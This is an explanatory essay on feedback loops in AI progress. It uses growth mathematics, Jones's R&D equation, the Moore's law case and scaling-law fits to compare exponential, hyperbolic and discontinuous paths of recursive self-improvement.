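# Feedback loops in AI progress: when self-improvement gives exponential growth, runaway growth or a sudden jump

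## What is the feedback loop, and what shapes can its growth take?

AI progress contains a feedback loop when AI systems help people build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. Engineers already use AI to write training code, look for better algorithms and run experiments. The loop's effect on the pace of progress is much less settled. It might speed up progress only briefly, keep progress on a steady exponential, or make each advance arrive sooner than the one before.

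The argument for runaway growth goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

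This establishes the direction of change but very little else. Good did not say how fast the improvement would be. The closest he came to a number was a guess that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He also wrote, in reply to a science fiction story, that a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition", which does not sound like an explosion.

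The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and added a premise that Good had left unstated. This premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The premise could be false. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then rise with every generation but never get more than about 21% above its starting level.

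Improvement can also continue forever but remain slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, describes a case where the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows without limit, but barely faster than linearly. The post considers it very plausible that extra computing brings diminishing returns in machine design, as it does in chess. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it need not if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop.

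Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it describes only the gains per generation of machines and doesn't specify how many months a generation takes.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

Compound interest illustrates the basic terms. An account of 100 pounds at 7% a year earns 7 pounds in its first year and 7.49 in its second, because the interest also earns interest. The growth rate is 7% a year, and the doubling time, which is how long the balance takes to double, is a little over ten years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation.) Growth is exponential in the strict sense when the percentage stays constant, even though the pounds added each year keep increasing. Exponential growth can be slow, though people often use the word for any steep curve. An account at 0.1% also grows exponentially, but takes about 700 years to double.

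On an ordinary graph, the balance curves upward. On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 100 to 200 is as tall as the gap from 200 to 400. The balance doubles about every ten years, so it forms a straight line on this scale, and the line's steepness is the growth rate. Growth is faster than exponential if the line bends upward and slower if it flattens.

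Cunningham and colleagues give an AI example. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or roughly once every nine months if the pace was steady, which two end points alone can't show.

The shape of growth also depends on how progress is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with chess ratings. The Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant pace, so their progress can correctly be described as linear in rating or as exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

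### Five shapes

The table follows five imaginary technologies. All start at 100 and all gain 10% in the first period.

| Period | Slowing | Exponential | Super-exponential, no end date | Hyperbolic | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 123 | 122 | 121 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 140 | 138 | 133 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 163 | 157 | 146 |
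| 5 | 150 | 161 | 192 | 183 | 161 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 231 | 220 | 418 |
| 7 | 170 | 195 | 281 | 275 | 459 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 349 | 367 | 505 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 440 | 550 | 556 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 563 | 1,100 | 612 |

In this example, *slowing* growth adds ten points every period. The technology keeps improving, but ten points are a smaller and smaller share of the total, so the growth rate drops from 10% to about 5%. Slowing growth also includes curves that level off entirely. *Exponential* growth stays at 10% per period, as in the savings account.

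Growth is *super-exponential* when the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, so that doublings get shorter. In the fourth column the rate rises by two points each period, from 10% to 12% to 14% and so on. The first doubling takes 5.2 periods, the second 3.4 and the third 2.7. The doubling times keep shrinking, but by less each time, and their sum grows without limit. The curve therefore has a finite value at every date.

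*Hyperbolic* growth is also super-exponential, but it reaches infinity in finite time. In the fifth column, each doubling takes half as long as the last: 5.5 periods, then 2.75, then 1.375. These times add up to 11, so infinitely many doublings fit in before period 11, when the curve reaches infinity. (In other hyperbolas, the doubling time shrinks by a different constant factor, with the same result.) The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, make the same distinction. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any given moment, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Ord uses "singular growth" for every curve with such an end date, whether or not it is a hyperbola.

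The mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do so. The model must stop fitting before that date, perhaps because the technology nears some ceiling. A hyperbola could still be the best description of progress over a short period in which capability grows enormously.

The two accelerating columns are hard to tell apart early on. The hyperbola trails the milder curve through period 7, though it ends up far ahead. With the measurement error in real data, someone who saw only the first few rows would have little chance of picking out the curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

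The last column contains a *jump*, or discontinuity. The technology grows at 10%, makes ten periods' worth of progress in a single step in period 6, and then returns to 10% growth. On a logarithmic graph, this would look like two parallel straight lines with a vertical step up between them.

The hyperbola is continuous, even though its final row goes from 550 to 1,100. It reaches 733 halfway through that period and 880 three quarters of the way through, and it passes through every level between 550 and 1,100. The jump column skips the levels between 161 and 418, so even a finer table would have no entries there. Apart from that one step, the jump column is an ordinary exponential, so its growth is discontinuous but not explosive. "Explosive" is a claim about how the growth rate changes, while "discontinuous" is a claim about skipped levels, and a person can hold either one without the other.

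Debates about AI have often blurred this distinction. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, quoted by Cunningham, contrasts a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the wider economy ("slow takeoff"). Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, also quoted by Cunningham, put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, so even the "slow" scenario involves a drastic acceleration. AI systems arrive in separate releases, which makes all progress a little step-like. A release counts as a discontinuity only when it brings many years of progress at the earlier rate, whatever the cause.

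A loop can also speed up progress without changing the shape of its growth. If AI assistance made everything happen ten times faster, exponential growth would still be exponential, but steeper. Ord points out that each year would then bring a decade of progress, along with much of the danger people associate with an explosion.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, with popularising the term and probably coining it. He meant an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Companies today mostly use one model to help train another, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" refers to.

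The larger problem is that people use the term for different strengths of feedback. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, has sorted these uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement. Ord does too, and deliberately includes cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains fade.

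Others reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for feedback that amplifies itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and friction never weakens the process. Lambert expects no RSI by that standard in the next few years, only a "lossy" version with progress closer to linear.

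The remaining criterion is full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* on the news site Axios, similarly defines RSI as building better versions "without human guidance".

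Because these definitions differ so much, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. That is clearly RSI under the broad definition, but under its own definition the company says, "We are not there yet." Autonomy also doesn't determine the growth curve. A fully automated laboratory could slow down if new ideas became too hard to find, while a laboratory that still employed people might accelerate. METR's researchers decided to stop using RSI as a technical term and to discuss the strength of the feedback instead. That seems the right choice, because the strength determines the shape of the growth.

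### The quantities behind the loop's strength

Six quantities describe the strength of the loop. *Software quality*, written A, is a single number for the capability or efficiency of AI software. Better software gets the same result from less computing power, just as a more efficient car travels the same distance on less fuel.

*Human labour*, L, is the amount of work that people put in, like the number of clerks in an accounts office. *Research effort*, E, is the effective amount of work done by people and machines together. If each clerk gets a spreadsheet, the same staff can do far more sums, so E rises while L stays the same.

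How much E goes up depends on the *tool feedback strength*, φ (phi). If a workshop makes its own lathes, and lathes that are 1% better let it do 0.5% more work, φ is 0.5. At φ = 0, better AI software would not help AI researchers. φ = 1 represents full automation, where L is a fixed stock of computing power instead of people. If better software halves the computing power each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many.

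Progress speeds up less than proportionally as research effort grows, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The *duplication parameter*, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research effort rises by 1%. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 41% faster. Lambert describes how this might look with AI agents: a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, some people can make use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to come up with the same ideas.

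*Idea difficulty*, β (beta), measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as software quality rises, since the easiest ones tend to be found first. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that a given amount of effort brings. φ and λ drive the loop forward and β slows it, and the balance between them determines whether each doubling of software quality takes less or more time than the last.

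## When does the loop give exponential growth, and when something faster or slower?

AI progress can stay exponential even when AI tools speed up AI research year after year. This happens when the human workforce grows by a steady percentage and the tools help too little for progress to sustain itself. The feedback loop then raises the exponential growth rate. Growth becomes runaway only if the help from better software outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the help is weaker than that and the workforce stops growing, progress slows down. The mathematics is easiest to follow in a model without people, so that comes first.

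### Growth when software quality is the only input

The simplest model of the loop is dA/dt = k·A^p. The left side is the speed at which software quality A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the feedback exponent p determines how strongly the speed responds to A. If A doubles, the speed rises by 41% at p = 0.5, by 100% at p = 1 and by 183% at p = 1.5. (Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this exponent as r, a letter that other papers use for the returns to research effort.)

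Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = k·A^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

To find out when A reaches a given level, put everything that involves A on one side, which gives dA/A^p = k·dt. Adding up both sides from the starting level A₀ gives, for any p other than 1:

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t

If p is below 1, the right side grows by the same amount every year, and A is the right side raised to the power 1/(1−p). At p = 0, A grows linearly. At p = 0.5, the square root of A grows linearly, so A grows quadratically. For any p below 1, A keeps rising forever, but any growing exponential eventually overtakes it.

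If p equals 1, the equation becomes dA/A = k·dt, and its solution is the ordinary exponential A = A₀·e^(kt).

If p is above 1, the exponent 1−p is negative, so the left side is really 1/A^(p−1). It shrinks by the same amount every year and hits zero at a definite date. A is infinite at that moment. The date is

t* = 1/((p−1)·g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Only the current growth rate and p matter, and a faster start or a higher exponent brings the date closer.

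Doubling times give the same result with less algebra. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(p−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long. Each doubling is therefore 29% shorter than the last at p = 1.5 and 41% longer at p = 0.5. The table gives the total months needed if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doublings completed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
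| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 29 | 24 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 53 | 36 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 87 | 48 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 135 | 60 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 898 | 120 | 39.7 |
| All of them | never | never | 41.0 |

Ten doublings multiply A by about 1,000. They take 75 years in the first column, ten years in the second and a little over three years in the third, where the infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the next six weeks. This matches the formula for the end date. A first doubling of 12 months at p = 1.5 means an initial growth rate of about 59% a year, which puts the end date 1/(0.5 × 0.59) = 3.4 years, or 41 months, after the start.

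An exponent very close to 1 is nearly impossible to distinguish from 1. At p = 1.01, again with a first doubling of 12 months, each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the last, and the end date is about 145 years away.

### Jones's growth equation

The exponent p lumps several forces together. To separate them, most recent models of the loop use an equation from the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones argued that the history of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and changed the equation so that long-run growth depends on things like population growth instead. In the notation used here, it is

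dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A was originally the technology of a whole economy and L the number of its researchers. The constant δ sets how productive they are. Duplication of work enters through λ, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (Economists often write the exponent 1−β as φ, which has nothing to do with the tool feedback strength φ.)

To turn this into a model of AI research, replace the researchers L with research effort E = L·A^φ, which includes the help they get from AI. This gives

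dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1+λφ−β)

If L is fixed, δ·L^λ is constant, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^p, with p = 1 + λφ − β. Better software adds λφ to the exponent by helping researchers, and the difficulty of finding new ideas subtracts β. Growth is hyperbolic if λφ is above β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λφ is below β.

Under full automation, φ = 1 and L is now a fixed stock of computing power. The condition for runaway growth is then λ > β, or equivalently r = λ/β > 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through an example with λ − β = 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the growth rate is ten times higher after roughly 17 months. The example is an illustration, and its input values are uncertain.

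Even the condition λφ > β may not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives it from a model with fixed human labour and computing power, but finds that AI must also take over the remaining research tasks fast enough.

The equation also assumes that λ is constant, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible because research can be split into only so many useful pieces at once. It still considers an explosion likely. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

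### A toy model in which breakthroughs get harder

A common argument against runaway growth uses an even simpler model, in which an AI system's intelligence I depends on the accumulated research R. The AI does all the research, so R grows at rate I. If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, both grow exponentially.

If each breakthrough adds slightly less than the last, so that I = R^(1−ε) for some positive ε, then intelligence grows only as a power of time, not exponentially, however small ε is. With I = R^(2/3) it grows with the square of time, and with I = √R it grows linearly. On this view, an intelligence explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns at all, which would be very unusual.

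The reply is that a clever trick usually makes a program some percentage more efficient, say 10%, whereas the model assumes it adds a fixed unit of efficiency however good the program already is. If tricks worth 10% each arrive at a rate proportional to I, the percentage growth rate of I is also proportional to I, which makes growth hyperbolic (p = 2). Tricks can then become considerably harder to find before growth slows to an exponential.

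Both arguments fit into Jones's equation. The toy model has λ = φ = 1 and β = 1/(1−ε), so β = 1 in the case it treats as free of diminishing returns, even though ideas are already getting harder to find at that value. The reply starts from β = 0 and gives exponential growth only once β rises to 1. The disagreement is therefore about how large β is, not about the mathematics.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle whether the loop would give faster or slower than exponential growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) surveys the evidence with λ set to 1 and gives a β of about 0.2 for computer chips, about 3 for the US economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. A fully automated loop would grow faster than exponentially with the value for chips, and slower than exponentially with the others.

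The toy model also leaves out people. This matters a good deal, because a growing workforce can keep progress exponential even when returns diminish.

### Growth when the human workforce is growing too

Let human labour L grow at a constant rate n. From the equation above, the growth rate of software quality is

g = δ·L^λ·A^(λφ−β)

Suppose λφ is below β, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The growing workforce pushes g up, because L^λ grows at the rate λn. Rising software quality pulls g down, because A^(λφ−β) shrinks at the rate (β−λφ)·g. The growth rate stays constant when these cancel, which happens at

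g = λn/(β − λφ)

With φ = 0 this is λn/β, Jones's result for an economy without tool feedback. The feedback makes the denominator smaller and the growth rate larger. The next table sets λ = β = 1 and lets the workforce grow by 20% a year. (These are continuously compounded rates, so 200% a year means multiplying by about 7.4.)

| Tool feedback strength φ | Steady growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
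| 0 | 20% a year | 42 months |
| 0.5 | 40% a year | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 200% a year | 4 months |

All three rows show exponential growth. At φ = 0.5, the growing staff alone would improve the software by 20% a year. That improvement makes the staff 10% more effective each year, which adds 10 percentage points to the growth rate. Those points add 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 40% a year, so the loop doubles the growth rate. If the company kept its staff the same size, the same loop would have p = 0.5, and progress would slow as in the first column of the earlier table.

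A loop that is too weak to sustain growth on its own therefore multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − λφ/β) and leaves the curve exponential. The multiplier can be very large, and near the threshold it is very sensitive to φ. Raising φ from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, doubles the growth rate to 400% a year. Someone who measured φ with an error of 0.05 could be confident that growth would stay exponential but have little idea how fast it would be.

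AI may currently be in this range. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if one extra point on a capability index raised research productivity by 15%, and that the actual figure is about 9%. Taken at face value, these figures give a λφ/β of 0.6 and a multiplier of 2.5. But the formula assumes that feedback strength is constant, and they find that the 9% figure has been rising.

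### How growth settles at the steady rate

Progress moves toward the steady rate from either side. In the example above with φ = 0.5, the steady rate is 40% a year. If progress is temporarily running at 60% a year, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can make up for, and the growth rate falls by 10% a year. If progress is running at 20%, the growth rate rises by 10% a year.

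The adjustment can take a long time. Jones derives a formula for how long growth takes to get halfway from its initial rate to its steady rate, which also applies to the model with tools. Suppose the rate of progress is 20% a year when a new kind of AI tool raises φ from 0 to 0.5. Growth then takes about five and a half years to reach 30%, halfway to its new steady rate of 40%. If the tool raises φ to 0.9 instead, growth takes twelve years to reach 110%, halfway to a steady rate of 200%.

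During those twelve years, progress would be faster than exponential. The growth rate would climb from 20% to 110%, and the curve would bend upward on a logarithmic graph, much like the beginning of a hyperbola. It would later straighten out. A few years of acceleration should therefore follow any large improvement in research tools, even one below the threshold.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds investment in physical capital to an equation of this kind and shows that the innovation process itself can make the steady growth path unstable, so that growth moves in cycles.

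### Why a growing workforce removes the knife-edge

Economists call exponential growth with fixed inputs a knife-edge because it requires λφ to equal β exactly. Nothing in the model makes them equal. λφ describes how useful software is to researchers, and β describes how quickly good ideas run out. If they differ even slightly, the growth rate eventually either falls toward zero or rises without limit.

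With a growing workforce, any value of λφ below β gives exponential growth, and the value affects only the rate. This makes a long run of steady growth much less surprising. Such a run is weak evidence that a loop is exactly at its threshold and much better evidence that some input has been growing.

The workforce itself must now grow exponentially, which could seem like another coincidence. Jones answers that a model can take population growth as a historical fact, and that there is also a physical reason for it. Cells divide, so the number of new cells is proportional to the number already there. Unchecked, some bacteria double every twenty minutes. Ideas and machines have no comparable reason to grow in proportion to themselves.

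The second answer is weaker for an AI company, whose staff grows by hiring. A company can expand much faster than the population for some years, but not indefinitely. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, and by 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. In the formula, this 38% drop in n lowers the steady growth rate by 38% too, whatever the value of φ. If n falls to zero, the steady growth rate also falls to zero, although software quality keeps rising ever more slowly. If the workforce shrinks at a steady rate, software quality approaches a ceiling.

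### At the threshold and above it

When λφ = β, the denominator of the steady-rate formula is zero and the formula stops applying. The growth rate is then g = δ·L^λ, which doesn't depend on A, so progress is exponential if the workforce L is fixed. If the workforce grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and progress is super-exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

Above the threshold, growth is singular even with a fixed workforce, and adding people only brings the end date forward. In the example with p = 1.5, the end date was 41 months away. It would be about 31 months away if the initial growth rate were the same but the workforce grew by 20% a year.

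Jones reaches the same threshold by a different route. In this version machines do a share α of research tasks, people do the rest, and the stock of machines grows along with the economy. With λ = 1, the steady growth rate is n/(β−α), so α plays the part that λφ plays above. If β is two-thirds, growth explodes once machines do more than two-thirds of research tasks, so full automation is not necessary. (Jones counts α = β as explosive too, but at exact equality the model's growth rate stays finite at every date.)

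Jones acknowledges a serious problem with this model. Research tools have improved immensely over the past hundred years, with computers, lasers and the internet. The formula implies that this should have sped up growth, but growth rates in the United States did not rise. Perhaps they would have fallen without the new tools, since ideas were getting harder to find. Jones still concludes that the account of automation is incomplete.

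### Moore's law: a loop that stayed exponential

Computer chips are a well-documented example of a feedback loop that gave steady exponential growth rather than runaway growth. Engineers use computers to design chips, so better chips help them design the next ones. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year known as Moore's law.

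The rate stayed so steady because research effort kept growing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version (2017), they divided the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by about 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold.

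If λ = 1, research effort growing at 6.8% a year and chip density growing at 35% a year imply an idea difficulty of about 0.2. Each doubling of research effort went along with about five doublings of chip density, which is a very high return.

The figure of 0.2 probably already includes much of the help that engineers got from better chips. Bloom and colleagues counted how many people the spending could pay for, which is closer to L than to E. If an engineer's computer became faster at no extra cost, the additional work would show up in their data as ideas being easier to find. Their estimate is therefore closer to β − λφ than to β. It is still above zero, so the loop was below the threshold and progress depended on growing effort. The model implies that if research spending had stayed at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year by 2014, and density would have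 doubled about ten times instead of about 22.

Such high returns did not lead to runaway growth because better chips replaced few of the researchers. Returns to research effort determine how much progress comes from more effort, but runaway growth also requires that progress to produce more effort, and in chip design it produced little. Chip density rose about three-million-fold. If effective research effort had risen in proportion, the industry could have cut its staff drastically and still accelerated. Faster chips sped up calculations and simulations, but engineers still did most of the other work, and companies had to keep hiring. Chan and colleagues think this is probably how AI differs from chips. Past technologies also helped to improve themselves, but AI systems could replace people in a growing share of the research.

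Chips did feed back into research through money. Bloom and colleagues suggest that because chips are useful almost everywhere, demand for better ones grew fast enough for companies to find it worthwhile to keep expanding research even as each researcher achieved less. Better chips therefore caused some of the growth in L. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the technological one, and finds that growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns. For chips, the two loops together evidently did not push growth above its steady 35%.

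The result could be different if AI did the chip research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 65% that, with research automated, better chip technology would be enough to sustain accelerating progress even without better software or more chip factories.

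## What would a straight line on a log-log graph of capability show?

A straight line on a log-log graph is consistent with slowing, exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on what the axes measure. Both axes are logarithmic, so the line is straight if every doubling of the horizontal quantity x multiplies the vertical quantity y by the same factor. This is a power law, y = c·x^s. Taking logarithms gives log y = log c + s·log x, so the exponent s is the slope of the line. When x rises by 1%, y changes by about s%.

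Four graphs of this kind come up in arguments about AI progress. Their slopes follow from the growth equations above.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Slope | What a straight line shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cumulative research effort | r | Steady returns to effort, with any shape of growth over time |
| Capability | Time since a start date | 1/(1−p) | Slower than exponential growth |
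| Capability | Time left until an end date | −1/(p−1) | Hyperbolic growth |
| Growth rate | Capability | p−1 | Exponential growth if flat, hyperbolic if rising, slower than exponential if falling |

### Capability against research effort

Let R be the total research effort so far. Tadepalli integrates Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β), and finds that A^β equals its starting value plus βδ times the running total of E^λ. The starting value soon becomes negligible. If effort grows exponentially, the running total of E^λ grows in proportion to R^λ, and so does A^β. A is therefore proportional to R^(λ/β), and the slope of the log-log graph is λ/β, which is r, the returns to research effort.

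Whether the loop runs away depends on φ as well as the slope. With a slope of 2, each doubling of cumulative effort brings two doublings of software quality, which bring 2φ doublings of research effort. If φ is 0.4, research effort rises by only 0.8 of a doubling for each doubling of cumulative effort, so the next doubling of cumulative effort takes longer. If φ is 0.6, research effort rises by 1.2 doublings and the next doubling of cumulative effort comes sooner. With human labour fixed, growth is therefore runaway only if r·φ is above 1, which is equivalent to λφ > β. This explains how chip density could grow only exponentially despite a slope of about five.

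The horizontal axis also has to include the work that AI does. If it counts only human effort, the steady-growth formula gives a slope of λ/(β − λφ), which already includes the feedback. For example, if λ = β = 1 and φ = 0.5, the true r is 1, so r·φ is 0.5 and the loop is well below its threshold. But the slope against human effort is 2, and multiplying that by φ would wrongly put the loop exactly at its threshold.

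### Model error against computing power

The best-known straight lines in AI are neural scaling laws. They relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces them from Cortes and colleagues (1993) through Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Kaplan and colleagues (2020) to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). A popular explanation is that the data already contain power laws, such as the one between a word's frequency and its rank.

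A recent example comes from Microsoft AI, whose fit *Universal scaling law* (2026) reproduces:

loss = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10²²)^(−0.177)

C is the computing power used in training. The first number is a floor that no amount of computing power would get below. The excess over this floor, plotted against C on a log-log graph, is a straight line with a slope of −0.177. Ten times the computing power cuts the excess by about a third, and halving the excess takes about 50 times the computing power.

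Such laws can predict very well. *Universal scaling law* forecast the training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from a set of much smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 saved checkpoints. The forecast extended about 130 times beyond the computing power covered by its data and came within 0.3% of the final loss.

But the formula relates loss to computing power, not to time. Halving the excess takes 5.6 doublings of computing power, which would take a company 5.6 years if it doubled its training budget every year and would never happen if it kept the budget fixed. If the budget grew hyperbolically, the loss would reach its floor at a finite date. The same straight line fits all three cases, so a scaling law is not evidence for or against accelerating progress.

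The slope can also vary with experimental conditions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a design in which the model grows during training gave a steeper line than the standard design, and its advantage widened with scale. A test run with eight times the computing power of the largest fitted run had a slightly lower loss than predicted. Switching to a different dataset improved performance on tasks by a constant factor, which shifts the line on a log-log graph without changing its slope. An AI researcher who found a better design could therefore change the slope that a forecaster was relying on.

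Loss is also only a stand-in for capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same mix of data, but that lower loss doesn't always bring a predictable gain, or any gain, on a particular task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tasks, but also a simple law that fits task accuracy once a model performs better than chance. A smooth line in loss may therefore lead to a smooth line in what people can do with the model, but this isn't guaranteed.

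### Capability against time since a start date

If dA/dt = k·A^p and p is below 1, A^(1−p) rises by the same amount every year. If time is measured from the moment when the formula gives A = 0, A is proportional to time raised to the power 1/(1−p). A log-log graph of A against time is then a straight line with slope 1/(1−p), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9.

Even a straight line with a slope of 10 shows growth that is slower than exponential. Capability rises 1,024-fold between year 1 and year 2, but the next 1,024-fold rise takes two years and the one after that takes four. The growth rate is the slope divided by the elapsed time, so it falls over time. Exponential growth would curve upward on this graph.

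The bend can be invisible if the start date is far enough back. Suppose the 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026 came at a steady exponential pace, and someone plotted it against the calendar year on a log-log graph. The numbers 2019 and 2026 differ by only about 0.3%, and over such a narrow range a logarithmic axis is almost the same as an ordinary one. The line would be almost perfectly straight, with a slope of about 1,900. Anyone who knew only that it was straight would wrongly conclude that progress was slower than exponential.

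### Capability against time left until an end date

For p above 1, the earlier solution makes 1/A^(p−1) proportional to the time left, so A is proportional to the time left raised to the power −1/(p−1). Each time the time left halves, capability doubles if p = 2 (a slope of −1) and quadruples if p = 1.5 (a slope of −2). Such graphs usually reverse the horizontal axis so that time runs from left to right and the line rises.

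This graph identifies a hyperbola if the end date is known in advance. In practice the analyst has to choose the end date, and that choice can make curves that are not hyperbolic look straight. The invented data below extend the super-exponential curve with no end date, from the five imaginary technologies described earlier. Its growth rate rises by two points each period.

| Period | Level | Growth in the next period | Periods left until period 17 | 28,000 ÷ (periods left)² |
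|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 17 | 97 |
| 2 | 123 | 14% | 15 | 124 |
| 4 | 163 | 18% | 13 | 166 |
| 6 | 231 | 22% | 11 | 231 |
| 8 | 349 | 26% | 9 | 346 |
| 10 | 563 | 30% | 7 | 571 |
| 12 | 966 | 34% | 5 | 1,120 |
| 14 | 1,760 | 38% | 3 | 3,111 |
| 16 | 3,401 | 42% | 1 | 28,000 |

An analyst in period 10 tries several end dates and keeps the one that makes the line straightest, which is about period 17. The line has a slope of −2, which implies p = 1.5, and it accounts for 99.9% of the variation (an R² of 0.999). The hyperbola in the last column stays within about 3% of every level up to period 10. By period 16 it is eight times too high, and in period 17 it is infinite, while the technology's actual level is about 4,800.

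The trick works because the end date controls how far the graph stretches recent years. An early end date spreads the latest points apart and flattens the curve, while a late one squeezes them together and steepens it. For most smoothly super-exponential curves, some date in between gives a nearly straight line. The floor in a scaling law is also an adjustable number, because nobody observes it directly and subtracting it makes the line straight. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) raises the possibility that the power-law form comes from fits too inflexible to show any other form.

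### Growth rate against capability

Plotting the growth rate against the level avoids choosing an end date. Since g = k·A^(p−1), the slope is p−1.

The same invented data do not form a straight line on this graph. In the first period, the level rises by 10% and the growth rate goes from 10% to 12%, which gives a slope of about 1.9. By period 10, the slope has dropped to 0.3. A hyperbola with p = 1.5 would have a slope of 0.5 at every level, so the steady flattening suggests that the curve is milder than a hyperbola.

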